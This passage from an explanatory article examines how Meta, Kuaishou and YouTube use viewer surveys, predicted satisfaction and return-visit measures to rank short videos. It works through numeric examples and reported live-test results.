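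Nobody could learn a person's taste from so few answers. Companies instead look for a general pattern, namely how survey answers relate to the predictions that the main ranking model already makes. A typical version works like this:

1. Show a one-question survey after a random sample of plays.
2. Turn each answer into a label, 1 for satisfied and 0 for not satisfied.
3. For each answered play, look up what the main model had predicted, such as the chance of a like or a skip.
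4. Fit a small model that estimates the chance of a 1 from those predictions.
5. Run the small model on every candidate video, since the main model makes its predictions for all of them.

The simplest small model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a number z and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survey answers have produced

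z = −0.5 + 8 × (chance of a like) − 2 × (chance of leaving within 2 seconds)

In the earlier comparison of a 10-second clip with a 120-second video, viewers would watch the clip for 8 seconds on average and the video for 60, so 22% would leave the clip within 2 seconds and 3% would leave the video that early. If the main model predicts a 1% chance of a like for the clip and 12% for the video, z is −0.86 for the clip and 0.40 for the video. The predicted chance of satisfaction is then 0.30 for the clip and 0.60 for the video, even if nobody has answered a survey about either one.

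### How much weight the prediction needs

The simplest way to use the prediction is to add it to the ranking score with a weight, w:

score = chance of reaching 50% + w × chance of satisfaction

The chances of reaching 50% were 0.54 for the clip and 0.37 for the longer video.

| w | Clip | Longer video | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.37 | Clip |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.52 | Clip |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | Longer video |
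| 1 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Longer video |

The order changes at a w of about 0.56, where 0.535 + 0.30w equals 0.368 + 0.60w. Below that, the service still shows the clip first, even though it collects survey answers and trains a model on them.

The extra term outweighs the clip's length advantage but does not remove it. If the longer video ran for 240 seconds and people still watched for 60 seconds on average, the chance of a viewer reaching 50% would fall to 0.14, and w would have to exceed 1.33. A service that first corrected the completion term for length could use one weight more safely across videos of all lengths.

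The required weight also depends on how well the small model separates good videos from bad ones. A model trained on few answers tends to predict scores close to the average. If it gave the two videos 0.40 and 0.50 instead of 0.30 and 0.60, w would have to exceed 1.67.

### Meta's survey model for Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a model of this kind for Facebook Reels, the User True Interest Survey model. Meta asks viewers in a random share of sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day and reduces each to a yes or a no. The small model takes as inputs the main model's predictions and new data describing the user's behaviour and the video.

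Before training, Meta weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied. For example, suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 occasional users see the survey. Forty heavy users reply, 28 positively, and ten occasional users reply, four positively. The raw share of positive replies is 64%. Each heavy user's reply stands for 25 people and each occasional user's for 100, so the weighted share is 55%. The correction relies on characteristics that the company has recorded, so it fails if, among users who share those characteristics, those who loved a video are more likely to reply.

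Meta compared the model with its older rules, which inferred people's interests from their behaviour. Precision is the share of a method's picks that viewers said were matches, and recall is the share of all matching videos that the method picked.

| Measure | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The three figures in each column together imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as a match. A rule that rejected every video would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rules. The survey model is clearly better than all of these, but more than a third of the videos it picks are still not a match.

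The older rules did badly because of a feedback loop, according to the abstract of the accompanying paper by Lv, Hogg and colleagues in the RecSys 2025 poster programme. The rules sorted videos into predefined interest groups and checked which groups a person had engaged with, but that engagement depended on what the ranking had already shown them.

Meta uses the model in two places. In the final ranking stage, its output is one input to the formula, so videos with a high predicted match get what Meta calls a "modest boost" and those with a low one move down. In the earlier stage, which gathers candidates, the model helps rebuild each person's list of interests so that matching videos become candidates, since the final stage can only rank videos that have already been gathered.

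In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reported better retention but gave no figure. It did not publish how long the test ran, the margins of error or the lengths of the videos shown.

These ratings are good evidence that the system did what Meta built it to do, but weaker evidence that viewers were satisfied, because the question is about interests. A keen cook might agree that a misleading cooking clip matches their interests and still wish they had skipped it.

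### Survey answers inside the main model

Kuaishou asks a more direct question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Li and colleagues use the answers to change the main ranking model instead of adding a term to its score. But billions of behavioural records would outweigh the few survey answers if the model learned from both in the same way.

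The team's solution has three parts. The survey answers update only a separate branch that predicts the answers and a small set of extra parameters beside the main model's lower layers. The main model uses the output of these extra parameters, but its own training cannot change them. Finally, when one video in a pair got a better answer than the other, an additional training penalty pushes the main model to rank it higher. The push is strongest where the main model separates the two videos less clearly than the survey branch does. The service uses only the main model to rank videos for real users.

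For seven days, Kuaishou tested the system on 5.1% of its main traffic in two settings.

| Change against the existing model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Video views | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Views rose more than watch time in both settings, so watch time per view fell slightly. Shorter videos could explain the drop, but the team did not report video lengths.

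The timing of the questionnaire could hide some clickbait. Kuaishou shows it only after someone has watched 7 seconds or half of the video, so that people judge something they have properly seen. In the earlier invented example, viewers needed 7 seconds to realise that a 12-second clip was empty, but the questionnaire would appear after 6 seconds, before they were disappointed. People who leave after 2 seconds never see it. In Meta's survey work by Bakhshi and colleagues, the question could follow any recommended video, including skipped ones, so it could also reach people who left early.

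Surveys can also target bad experiences directly. According to *USM* (2024), recommenders lean towards positive signals because negative ones are scarce. Its model predicts people's answers to in-feed surveys and corrects for who responds. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

### YouTube's surveys

YouTube has combined several goals in its ranking for years. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that learned competing objectives together, sharing parts of the network between them. *Zhao 2019*, a set of reading notes on the paper, divides the signals into engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and shares. In this division, the satisfaction signals still came from behaviour, though it was more deliberate than watching.

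YouTube said in 2021 that it surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts the ratings of everyone who was not surveyed. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them, which should show when the model drifts from what viewers report.

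Valued watch time combines ratings with measured watch time by counting only the time watched by people who would rate the video highly. Suppose a 10-second clip is watched for 5.7 seconds on average and 30% of its viewers would rate it highly, while a 2-minute video is watched for 51.9 seconds and 60% would. If ratings and watch time are unrelated, the clip averages 1.7 seconds of valued watch time per play and the video 31.1. The video's average is then 18 times the clip's, compared with nine times for plain watch time. Even if every viewer rated the clip highly, it would average only 5.7 seconds, so the measure removes time that people regret but keeps the bias towards long videos.

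YouTube now lists satisfaction surveys among eight primary signals for its recommendations, although its homepage relies mainly on watch history. YouTube tells creators that the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". According to Search Engine Journal, click-through rate and watch time also remain important. YouTube has not published the weight of any of these signals.

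### Why return visits are hard to learn from

Measuring return visits avoids the problem of people not answering, since the service records whether each user comes back. But the service has to wait for that record, which does not show which videos influenced whether the user returned.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google measured the delay on a service with billions of users in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022). They followed 2 million people who rarely visited, and only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. Among those who became frequent visitors over a longer period of ten months, the change took a median of 14 weeks. Some switched within a month, while others alternated between visiting more and less often before settling.

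Measuring a single video's effect on whether users return is harder still. Suppose 80% of users come back the next day, and one excellent video raises that to 80.1%. A company would need about 2.6 million users in each of two randomly assigned groups to detect the difference reliably. A large service can run that test for a new ranking system, but not for every video.

### Surrogates for a distant outcome

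Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicts the return visits but appears sooner, which medical researchers call a surrogate outcome. The candidates included how varied a person's topics were, how often they replayed something, whether they kept returning to the same topics and how quickly they came back to each part of the service. Among people who started with the same visiting frequency, topic variety was one of the measures that predicted more frequent visits five months later.

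Another candidate, the proportion of "high-quality" plays, brings completion back. The team counted a play as high-quality if the viewer passed a certain share of the item or a certain amount of time. Google withheld both thresholds. With invented values of 50% and 30 seconds, the clip from the earlier example would have a 0.54 chance of a high-quality play and the longer video a 0.61 chance, because viewers of the longer video need to stay for only 30 seconds instead of 60. Accepting either threshold therefore removes much of the penalty on long videos.

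A surrogate measure can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, if a service shows everyone shorter clips, completions rise, but people have no new reason to return. Wang and colleagues tested for this problem by using the chosen measures as rewards in a live recommender, and reported that long-term user experience improved.

Companies can also use surrogates to forecast an experiment's result before it ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* breaks a long-term effect into parts that depend on users' characteristics, their short-term behaviour and the version of the service they got. In two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, this method estimated the effects better than existing methods. Such forecasts are easier to trust when a company occasionally runs a test long enough to check them.

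### Learning the weights from return times

Kuaishou went further and trained its ranking on the return visits themselves. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which lead to better results later. The system chooses only the weights in the ranking score, so it doesn't have to work out how much each video contributed to a return visit. Each time the app requests six videos, the system sets eight weights between 0 and 4, for predicted behaviours such as watch time, likes, comments and long views. The app then shows the videos with the highest weighted scores.

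The system tries to keep the gaps between visits short. If T₁ is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, T₂ the following gap and so on, it minimises

T₁ + 0.95 × T₂ + 0.95² × T₃ + …

For gaps of 10, 8 and 6 hours, the first three terms add up to about 23 hours. Later gaps count slightly less, but an early request in a session counts as much towards the next gap as the last one does.

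Cai and colleagues had to deal with three problems:

- **Noise.** People return for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as a news event. The system therefore compares each gap with the gap it predicted. Roughly, someone expected back in 48 hours who returns in 24 gets a ratio of 0.5, and someone expected in 4 hours who returns in 8 gets a ratio of 2.
- **Differences between users.** Heavy users return quickly whatever they see, and would dominate the training. The team trained separate systems for very active and less active people.
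- **Delay.** The result arrives hours or days after the decision. The system also learns from immediate rewards, the sum of watch time and interactions such as likes, and gives less weight to old records that no longer resemble its current choices.

In a live test against a standard method for tuning ranking weights, the gains built up slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until about day 100 and then levelled off for most measures. A two-week test would have missed most of the improvement. People opened the app 0.45% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. The team considers a retention gain of 0.01% statistically significant at Kuaishou's size.

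The system still learns from immediate rewards, including watch time, so the result does not come from return visits alone. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction, but they did not ask users whether they were more satisfied.

### Satisfaction over a longer period

YouTube has combined the two routes by learning a ranking formula that aims at satisfaction accumulated over time. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, replaced a hand-designed formula with a small neural network. It takes the usual predictions of behaviour and orders videos by

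[chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving the page)] × lift

A video's lift is the future satisfaction expected if the person clicks on it, minus the future satisfaction expected if they leave the page without clicking. For example, if leaving is worth 5 points because the person often finds something good through YouTube's search, a video worth 6 points has a lift of only 1.

The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and accounting for the chance that a viewer leaves the page raised it by a further 0.66%. YouTube launched the system on the page where people watch videos, then on its homepage and Shorts.

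In one experiment, the team set the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the overall measure fell by 0.46%, probably because the page kept people who would have found something better elsewhere on YouTube. The formula accounts for sleep, work or friends only when they affect later use of YouTube. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues described earlier, W included all of these alternatives.

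The team also found that fixed weights have unstable effects. One change to the model's design shifted a secondary goal by 13.15%. When the system adjusted its weights automatically, the same change shifted that goal by only 1.46%. If a company sets a weight for satisfaction once, that weight may therefore have a different effect after the next update.

### Asking people whether they will come back

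Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta combined the two routes in one survey question, which asks how likely the person is to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They then predicted whether each person would come back the next day from their past activity, with and without the survey answer.

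Adding the answer raised the AUC of the prediction from 0.830 to 0.860, and from 0.630 to 0.700 for people with little recorded activity. Asking how well a video matched the person's interests did not help significantly. Meta's Reels model is based on that same question, and Meta credits the model with better retention. Both findings can be true, because choosing better videos across a whole feed can bring people back even if one answer about one video may not help much to predict whether they return the next day.

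The team trained a logistic regression to predict the answers and used it to adjust the existing ranking score. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer,

- the score rises by a fixed amount, α, when p is above 0.76;
- it falls by β × (0.38 − p) when p is below 0.38, with β between 0 and 1;
- it stays the same in between.

The gap between the thresholds keeps uncertain predictions from reordering videos, but it also limits what the survey can change. Suppose the existing score were the chance of reaching 50%, and p were 0.30 for the clip and 0.60 for the longer video. The longer video's score would not change, and the clip would lose at most 0.08. The clip leads by 0.167, so it would stay first whatever β the company chose.

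In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, and the prevalence of reported content fell by 1.36%. The adjustment seems to have been better at removing unwanted videos than at bringing people back. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that the test does not establish a longer-term effect on users.

### How each target can go wrong

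A system that rewards short gaps between visits scores a user who reopens the app after ten minutes above one who returns the next evening, though the first may be checking compulsively. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) suggests two warning signs that a platform is failing people's long-term preferences: many users regret their time on it, or many report a loss of self-control. Return visits alone would not reveal either sign. The report recommends surveys by outsiders to check whether platforms really optimise for long-term preferences.

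Survey answers avoid some of this problem, but most of these surveys ask about one video right after the viewer has seen it. Li and colleagues describe their questionnaire as a measure of immediate experience, so, like completion, it can miss regret about a whole session. Viewers can also be satisfied by false information. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very happy with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and it demotes such videos even when viewers are satisfied with them.

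Makers could also try to raise predicted satisfaction without satisfying anyone. In the invented formula above, the clip scored 0.30 partly because its predicted like rate was only 1%. If its maker begged for likes until that rate reached 12%, the score would rise to 0.50 though viewers thought no better of the clip. Checking the model against fresh survey answers, as YouTube does, would expose the error if it became common, and retraining could then reduce the weight given to likes. Makers could also ask viewers for good ratings, and would have more reason to do so if regulators made stated preferences the main signal, as the European Commission wants for TikTok.

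How a company selects its survey questions matters too. The results of Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that a company that kept only the questions that predict retention would drop the one about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, which comes closest to asking whether they were glad to have watched. Of the survey answers, the ranking would then use only those that serve the company's existing goal of retention.

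### Do satisfaction and retention rise together?

Companies can reply that more satisfied users come back more, so they rarely have to choose between satisfaction and engagement. The live tests support this. At Kuaishou, satisfied answers, watch time and retention all rose in the same week. Meta reported higher ratings along with higher engagement and retention. YouTube found that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, although a company might have expected it to reduce viewing.

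A feed full of videos that people dislike is also bad for business, so there should be many changes that help both users and the service. Christakopoulou et al. (2025) argue that recommenders trained only on engagement can drift away from what users say they want, and correcting that drift can benefit both.

The published tests probably make the agreement look stronger than it is, because companies mostly launch changes that improve their own measures and mostly write papers about what they launched. A ranking that made people happier but shortened their visits would be less likely to be launched or written up. The tests of survey signals were also short, one week at Kuaishou and two weeks in the work by Bakhshi and colleagues, so they can't show whether people who came back more often were glad of it months later.

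The two goals could also diverge later, since in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues a feed that is harder to put down benefits users only up to a point. A company might then have to accept a loss on its main measure to benefit its users. YouTube did not accept such a loss when it switched to watch time in 2012, because it lost views but gained viewing time, the measure it had just chosen.
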